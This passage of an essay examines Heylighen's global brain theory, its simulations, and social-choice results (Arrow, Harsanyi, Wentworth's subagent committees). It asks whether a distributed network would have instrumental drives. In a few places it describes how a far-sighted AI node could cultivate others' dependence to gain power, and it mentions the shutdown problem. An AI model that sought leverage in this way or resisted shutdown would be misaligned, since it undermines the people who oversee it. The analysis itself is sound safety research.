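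The Athabasca reviewer rejects the Wikipedia example, arguing that editors have a design in mind and can see the whole page, so an article is no more stigmergic than a house that somebody decides to extend. This seems too strict, since Grassé's definition requires only that earlier work prompts later work, and on Wikipedia it does. But the reviewer is right that editors differ from termites, because a network that coordinates through traces can still consist of members who plan.

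The reviewer's objection is stronger against another of Heylighen's examples, open-source software, which volunteers write and share freely. Linux, the best-known project of this kind, has thousands of contributors who find and solve challenges largely on their own. But a very small group tightly controls which contributions go in, so the results are assembled centrally.

### The mathematical model

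In 2012 Heylighen, Veitas, Weinbaum and their colleagues Evo Busseniers and Clément Vidal wrote a specification for a computer simulation of the theory. Heylighen, in *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain*, a seminar talk of May 2013, set out its main quantities. The model records the situation that an agent faces as a list of numbers, the situation vector, and what the agent wants as a second list, the need vector. The challenge is the difference between them:

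challenge = situation − need

Suppose the lists for the café owner cover kilos of coffee beans, working fridges and free tables. She has (2, 0, 6) and needs (5, 1, 4), so her challenge is (−3, −1, +2). This most naturally means that she is short of three kilos of beans and one fridge and has two tables to spare. A book club looking for two tables can use the spare ones but can't supply the beans or the fridge, so those needs remain for whoever hears of them next. Heylighen's agents likewise have limited abilities and needs and seldom extract all the benefit a challenge offers, so some is left for the agents who receive it later.

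The agents form a weighted, directed network, meaning that each link has a strength and the link from A to B can be strong while the link from B to A is weak. A link gets stronger when agents benefit from a challenge that travelled along it. Links that do more harm than good weaken and eventually disappear.

An example much cruder than a real simulation shows what this rule does. Agent A has links to B and C, each with a strength of 0.5. Passing a challenge to B brings a benefit of 2, and passing one to C brings a benefit of 1. After each round, we add a tenth of each benefit to the strength of its link, then rescale the two strengths so they add up to 1.

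- The link to B goes to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the link to C to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.
- Their sum is 1.3, so after rescaling the link to B has a strength of 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54, and the link to C has a strength of 0.6 / 1.3, or about 0.46.

After a second round with the same benefits, the strengths are about 0.57 and 0.43. They eventually settle at two thirds and one third, the same proportion as the benefits. If C brought no benefit, its link would shrink every round, to about 0.08 after ten.

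In this version, A always passes one challenge along each link. Suppose instead that A sends more challenges along the stronger link, so that the total benefit from each link is also proportional to its strength. This seemingly small and arguably realistic change stops the strengths from settling at two thirds and one third. The link to B reaches about 0.70 after ten rounds and 0.99 after fifty, because more challenges bring more benefit, which strengthens the link and brings still more challenges. A ends up sending almost no challenges to C, although each one it sends still does some good.

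Both versions fit the description that useful links grow stronger. In one, A keeps two partners, and in the other it comes to depend on a single partner that was only twice as good. A detail of the rule can therefore determine how a self-organising network distributes influence, so a verbal description of the theory isn't enough to predict the distribution.

### What the simulations found

Busseniers presented a first simulation to the same seminar a week after Heylighen's talk, in *Simulating the Global Brain with MATLAB*. Its agents pass challenges to one another and try to relax them. The Global Brain Institute then developed software called Challprop to run simulations and analyse the results. The model specifies only how the parts behave, and the software was meant to show what the whole would do. Published figures from these simulations are hard to find. Heylighen's central claim is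 that the network becomes more and more efficient at getting the right information to the right people, but he introduced this as an assumption in the 2013 talk.

*Hierarchical organization versus self-organization* (Busseniers, 2014) gives numerical results for two simpler models and compares three networks of 121 nodes. The first is hierarchical, with clusters inside clusters, and each cluster has a leader linked to every node in it. The second grows by preferential attachment, so new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Busseniers counts it as non-hierarchical because the neighbours of a well-connected node are about as likely to be linked to one another as the neighbours of any other node. The third links pairs of nodes at random.

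In the first model, each node starts with a random shade of grey between 0 (black) and 1 (white). At every step, each node's shade moves halfway towards the average shade of its neighbours. Busseniers then measured how well each node matched its neighbours and how far its shade was from the rest of the network. In a separate test, Busseniers removed nodes one by one at random to see how long the network kept its diameter, the number of links between the two nodes farthest apart.

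| Network | Links | Average match with neighbours (standard deviation) | Average difference from the whole network | Random removals before the diameter changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 1,025 | 131.7 (60.3) | 0.0353 | 68 |
| Preferential attachment | 928 | 124.4 (38.1) | 0.0126 | 33 |
| Random | 1,025 | 92.0 (21.4) | 0.0078 | 10 |

The hierarchical network does best on local agreement, but its nodes differ most from the network as a whole, because each cluster settles on its own shade. Its scores also vary most from node to node. Its leaders match their neighbours worst, because they sit between clusters with different shades, but they end up closest to the shade of the whole network. Busseniers takes this closeness as a sign of influence but admits that it is a rough one, since a node can be close to the rest either because the others followed it or because it followed them.

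When Busseniers removed nodes at random, the hierarchical network held together until more than half were gone. When she removed the best-connected nodes first, it fell apart at the sixth removal. Part of the gap between the first two networks came from the number of links. With 1,150 links, the preferential-attachment network lasted for 45 removals instead of 33, but the hierarchical network lasted longer with only 1,025 links.

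All the nodes in these runs follow the same rule, and no node directs the others. Some still have more influence, purely because of their position in the network. But Busseniers built the hierarchy into the simulation from the beginning, so it did not emerge during the runs.

The second model imitates an ecosystem. Each agent needs certain products and turns each of them into a different product, its waste, which its neighbours may need. At every step, the agent tries ten random changes to its list of needs and keeps the version that its neighbours' waste best satisfies. The agents thus come to need what their neighbours throw away. Similarly, people who never wanted a smartphone come to need one when their town's shops and offices assume that everyone has one.

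### Where the goals are

Goals enter Heylighen's model through the need vectors, and each agent has its own. No quantity in the model stands for what the network wants. No agent hands out tasks or has a view of the whole, and nobody decides centrally where a challenge goes next. As a description of what the designers put in, this supports the second step of the safety argument. (Whether one could add up all the agents' benefits and call the total the network's aim is a separate matter.)

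The agents, though, "try to maximize their benefit". The model replaces one large maximiser with many small ones, and the third step of the argument would apply to each of them. This is harmless for most agents. A café owner who maximises her benefit, for example, wants modest resources such as beans and a fridge. But agents can also be companies or AI systems, and the theory sets no limit on how capable they can be.

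In the ecosystem model, the agents' needs change to suit the network. If that happens on a large scale, the needs are no longer an independent source of goals, because they partly result from the connections they are supposed to explain.

The network also contains information that no agent holds. The ant colony's preference for the short path is stored in the scent on the ground, so an ant that preferred the long path would have trouble getting the colony to follow it. Heylighen's *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web* describes an earlier version of the idea, in which a group shares an external memory that any member can read and write. This memory stores problem states, possible actions and "preferences for actions". Link strengths play much the same role in the later model. They guide where the next challenge goes, and therefore which challenges receive attention at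 all.

Somebody also has to write the rule by which links change. In a simulation, the programmers choose one rule for every agent. On the internet, the companies that run search engines and social networks largely decide it. If the rule resembles the second version in the worked example, a few nodes will end up with most of the traffic, whatever individual users would have preferred.

The Brussels researchers do not consistently deny that the whole has goals. Busseniers defines an organisation as a structure that aims as a whole at "a global goal or a global pattern", and calls it self-organising if that goal arises from local interactions rather than from one or a few agents at the top. *Non dualism*, a paper in the library of Heylighen's university, goes further and treats self-sustaining networks of reactions as "super-agents" with memory and the ability to deliberate. It takes what philosophers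 call the intentional stance, describing a thing as if it had beliefs and desires because the description is useful. On this approach even the catalyst in a chemical reaction has desires, and a global brain would almost certainly have them too. Anyone who uses the Brussels theory to argue that the network has no goals therefore needs a narrower notion of a goal than the group's own.

### What the model leaves out

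In the model as Heylighen summarises it, agents don't lie. A simulation can calculate exactly how much each agent gained, but on the internet somebody has to report it, and that person may gain from misreporting it. Suppose that in the worked example A can't tell how much C really benefits it, and C claims a benefit of 3 instead of 1. After one round, C's link has a strength of about 0.53 and B's 0.47, so the worse partner gets the stronger link. The rule for strengthening links then rewards exaggerated benefits as much as real ones, which is what sellers rely on when they buy fake reviews for their products.

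Honesty matters even more in the institute's later work. Heylighen's *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* takes up Goertzel's idea of an "offer network", an economy that matches offers and demands without money. Offers count as opportunities and demands as problems, so matching them is a way of dealing with challenges. *The offer network protocol* (2016) gives the idea a mathematical basis and proposes using it to coordinate action against scarcity, pollution and poor governance. Suppose Ana has a bicycle and wants a desk, Ben has a desk and wants piano lessons, and Carla teaches the piano and wants a bicycle. No two of them can usefully trade, but all three can if the network finds the three-way exchange. If Carla can't play, Ben has given away his desk for nothing, and inspecting the bicycle and the desk wouldn't reveal the problem.

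Some researchers now build related systems out of AI agents. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes groups of agents that use market-like rules to coordinate on tasks such as mathematics and hardware design, and gradually develop specialised roles. These rules also depend on judging what each agent contributed.

A related gap in the rule, as Heylighen describes it, is that links change only according to how much the agents handling a challenge benefit. If a factory solves a customer's problem by dumping waste into a river, both gain and the link between them grows stronger. People downstream affect that link only if they are part of the exchange. They can raise a challenge of their own, but the network has meanwhile become better at causing the problem.

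The need and situation vectors also leave out power. An agent has needs, abilities and links, but it can't force others to do anything and has no reason to fear an agent that could. Yet inequality would probably develop in such a network even if everyone started out equal. *Hierarchical self-organization of non-cooperating individuals* (2013) reports that fairly simple rules are enough to produce a hierarchy among individuals who don't cooperate, and that the resulting structures are stable and adaptable. *Towards Self-organizing Bureaucracies* argues that even a highly distributed organisation will always have some members with more weight than others, because real networks are neither random nor uniform. These results don't mean that one node will end up in charge, but they make it unlikely that a global brain would remain a network of equals, and somebody could steer a network with strong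 hubs from those hubs.

Finally, the agents respond to each challenge as it arrives. Heylighen describes intelligence as a network of condition-action rules, each of which triggers an action when a condition is met, and nothing in such a rule requires the agent to think about its future position in the network. Real members do think about it, and a company can handle its customers' problems at a loss for several years, until their links to it are strong and their links to its rivals have weakened, and then raise its prices. Customers will drift back to the rivals if those links still exist, but otherwise they have nowhere else to send their challenges. An AI system with enough foresight could do the same. Other nodes' dependence is a resource for a node that plans ahead, and by Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot, such a node has a motive to acquire more of it.

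## Whether a network of many agents has a utility function

The Brussels model contains no quantity for what the network as a whole wants, but that is not enough to support the second step of the safety argument. A network might still have wants in the way a family can. A family may book a beach holiday every summer even though the beach is nobody's first choice, and a travel agent who knew only its bookings would say that it wants the beach.

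### Stored, fitted and scored

A system can have a utility function in three senses. It may store one, as a chess program does when it scores positions and picks the move that leads to the highest score. Its choices may fit one that it doesn't store. A woman travelling to her sister's wedding has no numbers in her head, but she chooses trains as if she did. Or an observer may use one to score the system, as a health ministry does when it rates a city by life expectancy, whether or not anything in the city responds when the figure drops.

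The reasoning about the chess robot applies only to a system that stores a utility function or whose choices fit one. A score that an observer assigns to a system gives no reason to expect it to have drives, just as an angler who scores a river by its trout has no reason to expect the river to protect them.

We also have to decide what counts as an outcome before we look at an agent's choices and ask whether a utility function fits them. Omohundro's traveller drives in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago. If the only outcomes are cities, no utility function fits his choices. But if "having driven the whole loop" also counts as an outcome, perhaps one that he enjoys, then some function does fit, and another would fit anything else he might have done.

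Heylighen says that nobody controls the network and that its knowledge is spread over all its components. If so, the network is unlikely to store a single utility function, but its choices might still be consistent with one.

### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose a village has money for a bridge, a clinic or a school, and the three members of its council rank the projects as follows.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
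|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | bridge | clinic | school |
| Beth | clinic | school | bridge |
| Chloe | school | bridge | clinic |

The council compares two projects at a time and decides by majority. Each member ranks the three projects consistently. Amir and Chloe prefer the bridge to the clinic, Amir and Beth prefer the clinic to the school, and Beth and Chloe prefer the school to the bridge. No utility function can represent the council's choices, because it would have to give the bridge a higher number than the clinic, the clinic a higher number than the school, and the school a higher number than the bridge.

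The council can also lose money this way. Suppose the current plan is the school, and each change of plan costs €1,000 in architects' fees, which the members think worth paying for a project they like better. A majority will vote to switch from the school to the clinic, then to the bridge, then back to the school. The village ends up with its original plan and is €3,000 poorer.

The French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls him a pioneer of social choice theory, the study of how a court, a committee or an electorate can reach coherent preferences or judgments from those of its members. Cycles need not be common. If three voters each rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or about 6 percent, produce one. If the options lie along a line, such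 as the size of a budget, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majorities never cycle.

Around 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He looked for a rule that turns the members' rankings into a consistent ranking for the group and meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists. In plain words they are:

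- The rule works whatever rankings the members have.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions.

A group can get a consistent ranking if it lets its preference between two options depend on a third. Suppose five villagers each give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank the bridge first, the clinic second and the school third. The other two rank the clinic first, the school second and the bridge third. The clinic gets 7 points, the bridge 6 and the school 2, and these points are a utility function of a sort. But if the school drops out, the bridge beats the clinic by three votes to two,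 so the village's preference between the clinic and the bridge depends on whether the school is an option.

Arrow's theorem only modestly supports the second step. It shows that no such rule guarantees a consistent ranking for every possible membership, but particular groups may still have one. Members who largely agree will rarely produce a cycle. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, predicts a global consensus about values and standards within decades. If he is right, the network's choices would fit a utility function better as the global brain matured. But he also expects more diversity, which would make them fit less well.

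### What a consistent group would maximise

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so a mild preference counts as much as a desperate need. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used the strength of preferences as well and reached a very different result. He assumed that each member, and the group as a whole, chooses between gambles as if maximizing expected utility. He also assumed what *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Ex-Ante Pareto, the condition that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

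Suppose two sisters have one concert ticket, and each gets a utility of 1 from going and 0 from staying at home. If they toss a coin for it, each has an expected utility of 0.5. They could also share the ticket by swapping at the interval, and suppose half a concert is worth 0.5 to each. Both sisters are then indifferent between tossing and sharing, so by Harsanyi's condition the family is indifferent too. A family that calculates expected utility must value the coin toss at the average of its values for the two outcomes, so it must value sharing at that average too. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes, and only a weighted sum of the sisters' utilities gives every mixture its average value.

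The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply all of one sister's utilities by ten, they describe her preferences just as well, but with the same weights they count ten times as much in the sum. So someone has to decide how to compare one person's benefit with another's.

Many families would also reject the assumptions. With equal weights, the sum is 1 whether the sisters toss a coin or the older one takes the ticket, so a family that follows the sum has no reason to toss it. A family that insists on tossing because it is fairer is reasonable, but its choices don't fit Harsanyi's calculation.

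The main limitation of Harsanyi's theorem for a global brain is that it assumes the group's choices already fit a utility function, which the second step denies. The theorem shows what a consistent network would maximise, but it gives no reason to expect a network to be consistent.

### Groups in which any member can object

There may be a middle way between a consistent maximiser and a council that pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that changes its pizza only if no member objects. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both. But it won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse.

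This differs from indifference. A person who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the coffee if a biscuit comes with it. The committee refuses to exchange pepperoni for mushroom even if a small extra comes with the mushroom, as long as the pepperoni lover values the extra less than the pepperoni. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent.

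No series of swaps can bring such a committee back to where it began with less money, because every swap it accepts leaves at least one member better off and none worse off. It is therefore an exception to the dilemma Omohundro drew from economics, that a system either behaves like a maximiser or can be exploited. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any system whose preferences contain no cycles, provided the number of possible states is finite. He leaves open whether the result extends to choices under uncertainty.

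His main real-world example is a financial market. Suppose a market consists of a tea lover and a coffee lover. If earlier trades made the tea lover rich, the market will hold mostly tea, and if they made the coffee lover rich, it will hold mostly coffee, even at the same prices. The market's choices depend on who has the wealth, which doesn't show in the prices, and the rich member won't hand the wealth back. So in general, no utility function fits the market's choices. Challenge propagation has a similar hidden history because the strengths of the links depend on past exchanges, so two networks with the same members and needs can send the same challenge to different places.

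Heylighen writes that people's preferences form a partial order, in which some pairs of things have no fixed ranking because we prefer one or the other in different contexts. He concludes that no one-dimensional quantity can capture value in general.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, adapt the weighted sum to such cases by using a set of weightings instead of one. Suppose a group of two allows any weighting that gives each member between one third and two thirds of the total weight. If a project raises one member's utility by 3 and lowers the other's by 1, the weighted sum is positive under every permitted weighting, so the group wants the project. If it raises one member's utility by 3 and lowers the other's by 2, the sum is positive when the member who gains has two thirds of the weight and negative when that member has one third,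 so the group has no preference. Wentworth's committee is the extreme case that allows every weighting, including those that give one member all the weight.

If a global brain resembles such a committee, the second step is true. But the network could still have the drives, because a committee with incomplete preferences still has firm preferences wherever its members agree. The nodes of a global brain disagree about many things, but nearly all of them need the network to keep running, and most would welcome more energy and computing power for it. Because the drives serve almost any final goal, agents with different final goals are especially likely to agree on them. Some nodes may still block growth that would mainly strengthen a rival.

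### Contracts between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee. He credits Nate Soares with persuading him that its members would gain by signing contracts that make them act as one maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, using themselves as the committee. They assign these utilities to three of the toppings.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
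|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto one from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that half the time David and John start with mushroom and are offered only anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and are offered only pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so David's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 and John's is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they still get anchovy half the time but get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half, which raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2.

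If they start with anchovy 80 percent of the time, David would lose from this contract because he would give up his anchovy far too often. They can fix this by letting chance decide whether he gives up his veto. If John always gives up his veto and David does so with a probability of one quarter, anchovy turns into pepperoni 20 percent of the time and mushroom turns into anchovy 20 percent of the time. The amount of anchovy is again unchanged, and each gains 0.2.

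Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is possible whenever a group prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. The members can keep improving their position until no such case is left, and at that point a utility function fits the group's choices. They see this as bad news for the proposal that prompted their post. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had suggested using incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to get a capable AI system to let people switch it off.

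It also weakens the second step. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if a market's members are passing up gains, a third party could arrange the contracts and keep a share, and they ask economists who deny that markets act like a single agent why they aren't rich yet. Heylighen expects the global brain to do this kind of brokering. He writes that part of the function of intelligence is to resolve inconsistencies among values, either by a good trade-off or by a solution that satisfies them all. The better the network becomes at this, the more closely its choices should fit a utility function.

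### Where the contracts would fail

The contracts depend on conditions that a worldwide network would often fail to meet. One of several that Wentworth and Lorell name is that the members expect similar offers. Suppose David thinks they will start with mushroom one time in five, and John thinks three times in five. Each then believes his own veto is the more valuable one to keep. David gains only if he is less than half as likely as John to give up his veto, and John gains only if David is more than three quarters as likely as John to do so. No contract satisfies both. Differences of opinion also make bets and insurance possible, and Wentworth and Lorell think these might rescue the argument, but they haven't worked out how.

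The value of an outcome can also change after the parties sign a contract. If David and John hope to trade a mushroom pizza for something better, it is worth less to them as the time left to trade it runs out, so the contract has to include a policy for changing circumstances. And when many contracts would benefit both sides, each side may hold out for the one it likes best, and they may never sign any.

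The argument also assumes that members look ahead when they sign but judge each later offer only by what they hold at the time, which its authors acknowledge is odd. This makes sense if a designer or an evolutionary process sets the preferences in advance. If the nodes of a global brain simply respond to challenges as they come, the assumption fits only if somebody, such as the company that runs a platform, designs the rules for them.

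Such contracts are harder to make as the number of agents grows. Two friends can easily agree on one, but billions of nodes that join and leave can't all sign, nobody can enforce a promise across the whole network, and people who haven't been born yet can't take part. Contracts are more likely among companies, governments and AI systems that deal with one another repeatedly and can check that the others keep their promises. The network might then contain a few blocs that each act roughly like one maximiser, even though the network as a whole doesn't. The second step would be true of the whole network, but the blocs could still be dangerous to anyone outside them.

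*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents the disagreement through two characters, N and J. N expects a market of competent participants not to pass up guaranteed gains. J replies that many real systems reliably avoid being drained of money, but far fewer take every guaranteed gain. J seems to be right about today's internet. Heylighen describes a traveller who wants a lift and could offer a room while away, but the request and the offer belong on different websites, and lending the room earns no credit towards the lift. He expects a universal protocol to connect them eventually, which would strengthen N's position.

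Thornley makes a different objection in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, which is that its argument considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza, one neighbour will swap it for anchovy, and another will swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they judge each swap separately, John vetoes the first and they keep the mushroom. If they look ahead, they can accept both swaps without acquiring a preference between mushroom and anchovy, and end up with pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. In *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), he argues more generally that arguments from exploitation are not theorems and rest on assumptions that might well be false.

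His objection can save the second step, but a group that avoids waste in his way has to plan several moves ahead together. The most promising reason to think that a global brain would lack drives was that it doesn't plan, and that reason wouldn't apply to a network that planned jointly.

### When a group is an agent

Some groups have beliefs and aims of their own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent if it is organised so that it forms a coherent picture of the world, has goals and acts on both. Majority voting on each question doesn't by itself ensure this coherence.

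Suppose three engineers must decide whether to open the gates of a dam. They should open them if heavy rain is coming and the reservoir is nearly full. The first engineer believes both. The second expects heavy rain but thinks the reservoir has room, and the third thinks the reservoir is nearly full but expects no heavy rain. They vote two to one that heavy rain is coming, two to one that the reservoir is nearly full, and two to one to keep the gates shut. Each engineer is consistent, but the team accepts both reasons for opening the gates and refuses to open them.

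The team can fix this by voting only on the two reasons and letting those votes determine the decision. It will then open the gates even though two of its three members would individually keep them shut. It makes sense to call this the team's own view, because nobody could work it out by counting the members' opinions on the gates.

Companies, courts and governments have procedures of this kind, but the internet as a whole does not. One Wikipedia article may give a town's population as 10,000 and another as 12,000, and both figures can stand for years because nobody has to reconcile them before acting on either. By List and Pettit's standard, a global brain in its present form therefore contains many group agents but is not one itself. The offer network Heylighen wants would come closer, because it would have to settle conflicting demands before matching them.

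### The greatest happiness for the greatest number

However, Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, gives the global brain an aim, the greatest happiness for the greatest number. The obvious way to measure this in the Brussels simulations is to add up the benefit that all the agents extract from their challenges. This total could be something the network aims for, or only a score that an observer calculates.

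The slogan doesn't define a single score. A plan that brings one person 100 units of happiness and nine people none produces more total happiness than a plan that brings ten people 5 units each, but the second plan makes more people happy. An unsigned reply, apparently Heylighen's, in the comments on *Towards a Global Brain* (2014), a page about one of his talks, suggests another standard, that the network is successful if every agent satisfies its personal needs. It describes the "collective need" as satisfying individual needs as far as possible. But the agents' needs don't imply that the network has a need of its own, just as a queue at the post office doesn't need a stamp because everyone in it does.

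Other participants in the thread raise similar objections. One asks whom the global brain would benefit and notes that values can't align in all cases. Another asks why the network should reinforce useful links when so much of what people share is spam or unverified. The reply is that a link gets stronger only if the receiver benefits, and nobody benefits from spam. This deals with spam, but it doesn't help someone who is neither sender nor receiver.

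Suppose Ivo and Marta enjoy swapping rumours about a local restaurant, most of them false. Each rumour gives the pair a total benefit of 3 and costs the restaurant's owner 5 in lost custom. Ivo also swaps recipes with a friend, which gives those two a total benefit of 2 and harms nobody. The net effect is 3 − 5 = −2 for a rumour and +2 for a recipe, so if Ivo sends equal numbers of each, the average is zero. But the rule for strengthening links counts only the 3 and the 2. If more messages go along the stronger link, rumours gradually replace the recipes, and the average net effect falls from 0 to −2 per message. The average benefit to the people using the links rises from 2.5 to 3, so an observer who measured only that benefit would report that the network was improving.

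Reinforcement can even make everybody worse off. For example, each pair among three people might enjoy gossiping about the third. If each link raises its two users' utility by 1.5 each and lowers the third person's utility by 5, everyone gains 3 from their own two links and loses 5 from the other, a net loss of 2. All three would prefer that nobody gossiped, but all three links grow stronger because their users enjoy them. This network violates Harsanyi's condition that the group prefers what every member prefers, so no positively weighted sum of its members' utilities can describe what it does.

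A score is plausibly a system's aim if the system changes course when the score drops. The chess robot changes its plan when it loses a queen. In the rumour example, the total falls steadily and no link responds, because no link's strength depends on the total. In the model as it stands, the greatest happiness is therefore a score an observer computes, not an aim of the network. Heylighen may sometimes mean it this way. In his 2007 paper he adopts Gaines's "collective stance", which treats a group as if it were an individual. He does so because he finds it useful, and he leaves aside whether society is strictly a superorganism. In his Vienna abstract, he also treats omnibenevolence as a forecast, expecting it to appear once the network's capabilities have grown far enough.

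Heylighen recognizes that an exchange can harm third parties, such as the neighbours of a farmer who sells land to a factory, and he proposes reputation as the remedy. The offer network would track how much each agent contributes to things that people value, including things without a price, such as clean air. An agent that did harm would lose reputation, and with it some of its ability to get its own demands met. If the restaurant's owner could mark Ivo and Marta down by the full 5, their rumours would bring them 3 − 5 = −2 and the link would weaken, so the rule would follow the total.

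A global brain can't be reliably omnibenevolent and also lack anything like a utility function, although Heylighen's optimism relies on the first and the safety argument on the second. If the remedy fails, the network has no aim of its own, but nothing makes it benevolent either. If the remedy works, the network responds whenever the total falls, and its choices begin to fit a utility function. The network would still correct harm after it happened and would not need to foresee it, so the chess robot's reasoning wouldn't automatically apply. That reasoning would apply if the network also began to predict which actions would raise the total and choose among them. Heylighen wants the offer network's software to search long chains of possible exchanges before anyone acts, which is a step in that direction.

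The utility function might not be the one he hopes for. He proposes to compute reputations by combining everyone's evaluations, weighted by the evaluators' own reputations, much as Google's PageRank rates a web page by the ratings of the pages that link to it. Each person's gains and losses would then be weighted by their reputation. If the restaurant's owner is new in town and her evaluation counts half as much as her neighbours', her loss of 5 counts as 2.5. The rumours still have a weighted net benefit of 0.5, so the link between Ivo and Marta grows stronger.

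## Intelligence without fixed goals

Asking whether a network's choices fit a utility function assumes that the network is already a fully formed agent with preferences. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, think that intelligence in its most general form is the process that first brings agents and their goals into being. If so, Omohundro's chess robot, whose goal never changes, is a poor model for a global brain.

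Machine-learning researchers have a similar term, "open-endedness", but they usually mean that a system keeps producing things that are new and still learnable, as in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025).

### Problems that nobody has set

The goal-based definition that Weinbaum and Veitas criticise comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Weinbaum and Veitas find it sensible for many purposes, but it assumes a ready-made goal, a sharp line between the agent and its surroundings, and an environment that the agent can explore but not fundamentally change.

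They argue that a goal turns a situation into a problem, and that finding the problem takes intelligence too. Suppose a couple inherit a farmhouse. They spend a year working out whether they want a home, a guesthouse or the money from a sale, and discover along the way how much they value living near their friends. The usual definition of intelligence covers the questions they face after deciding, such as which roofer to hire, but not the thinking that led to the decision.

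Weinbaum and Veitas argue that a universal goal containing all other goals would give an agent no direction, because whatever the agent did to achieve some of those goals would work against the rest.

They also point out that an environment may contain other intelligent agents. If two agents meet without knowing each other's goals, and those goals form as they interact, neither can treat the other as a fixed part of the environment to learn. This describes a global brain fairly well, since its members' environment consists mostly of other members.

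### How an agent comes to be

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon used the term "individuation" for the process by which an individual forms. He regarded each individual as a temporarily stable phase in a continuing process, whereas we normally start with individuals and ask what they do.

Weinbaum and Veitas illustrate this with two people who disagree but have to act together. Suppose two neighbours share a collapsing wall. One wants to rebuild it and the other wants a hedge. As they argue, one may persuade the other, or the quarrel may get worse, and what they want may change. If they agree to rebuild the lower half and plant above it, that agreement belongs to the pair and will shape their next dispute. Anything they leave unsettled, such as who pays, may later bring them closer or drive them apart. Weinbaum and Veitas hold that nobody could have deduced the result beforehand, because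 the neighbours were not following any existing rule.

Boundaries can form in the same unplanned way, because in most populations some members affect one another more than they affect the rest. An appendix to the paper gives a rough measure of this using entropy, which expresses in bits how unpredictable something is.

Suppose Ada and Bram eat every evening at one of two cafés, choose each equally often, and always go together. Each person's choice has an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss. Their two choices together also have only 1 bit, because Bram's tells us nothing new once we know Ada's. The pair's integration is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint one, so it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Cleo picks the same café as the pair three evenings out of four, which means that her choice shares about 0.19 bits of information with theirs. The "cluster index" is the ratio of the two:

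cluster index = integration within the group / information shared with the rest = 1 / 0.19 ≈ 5.3

An index far above 1 indicates a distinct group, so Ada and Bram form a group that excludes Cleo. If Cleo always ate with them, she would share 1 bit with the pair, the index would fall to 1, and the pair would no longer be a distinct group.

Repeated interaction then sharpens a cluster's boundaries. Weinbaum and Veitas assume that the more tightly a cluster's members are already integrated, the more they will interact in future, which is close to Heylighen's rule for strengthening links. If they are right, groups with their own boundaries will form inside a global brain even if nobody plans them.

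Weinbaum and Veitas think an agent's values also emerge gradually, much as prices do in a market. Three stalls may ask different prices for the same fish in the morning, but by noon word has spread and the prices have converged. No one chose the final price, but everyone acts on it. Weinbaum and Veitas define an agent's identity as a set of variables that stay within certain limits, so its identity and values form together.

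In 2015 Weinbaum and Veitas had no simulation of all this and listed one among the tasks ahead. Veitas's doctoral thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2019), set out to devise a computational model of individuation. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) also has "open-ended intelligence" in its subtitle but, drawing on Kant, holds that a system cannot form coherent goals of its own unless it already has some framework for organising raw data. Weinbaum and Veitas reject prior frameworks of this kind. If the newer paper is right, people who build such a system have more influence over its later goals than Weinbaum and Veitas allow, because the builders supply the framework.

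### Can any mind have any goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as independent, claiming that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Weinbaum considers this a "deeply flawed" understanding of intelligence. Goertzel's 2015 article quotes him as saying that "competence and goal co-evolve and co-determine each other".

Human learning offers many examples of goals changing as skill grows. A girl may take up the violin because her best friend plays it. After ten years of practice, she wants to play a late Beethoven quartet well, a goal that a beginner could not have in any detail. Her skill made the new goal possible, and the goal then led her to practise more.

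This shows that skills and goals tend to develop together in minds that grow up as ours do, but it does not refute Bostrom, who claims only that other combinations are possible. Weinbaum says that people could force future agents to follow rigid goals, which he compares to slavery and calls a very dangerous path. He and Bostrom disagree about whether such an agent is a good example of intelligence, but both think that somebody could build one and that it would be dangerous.

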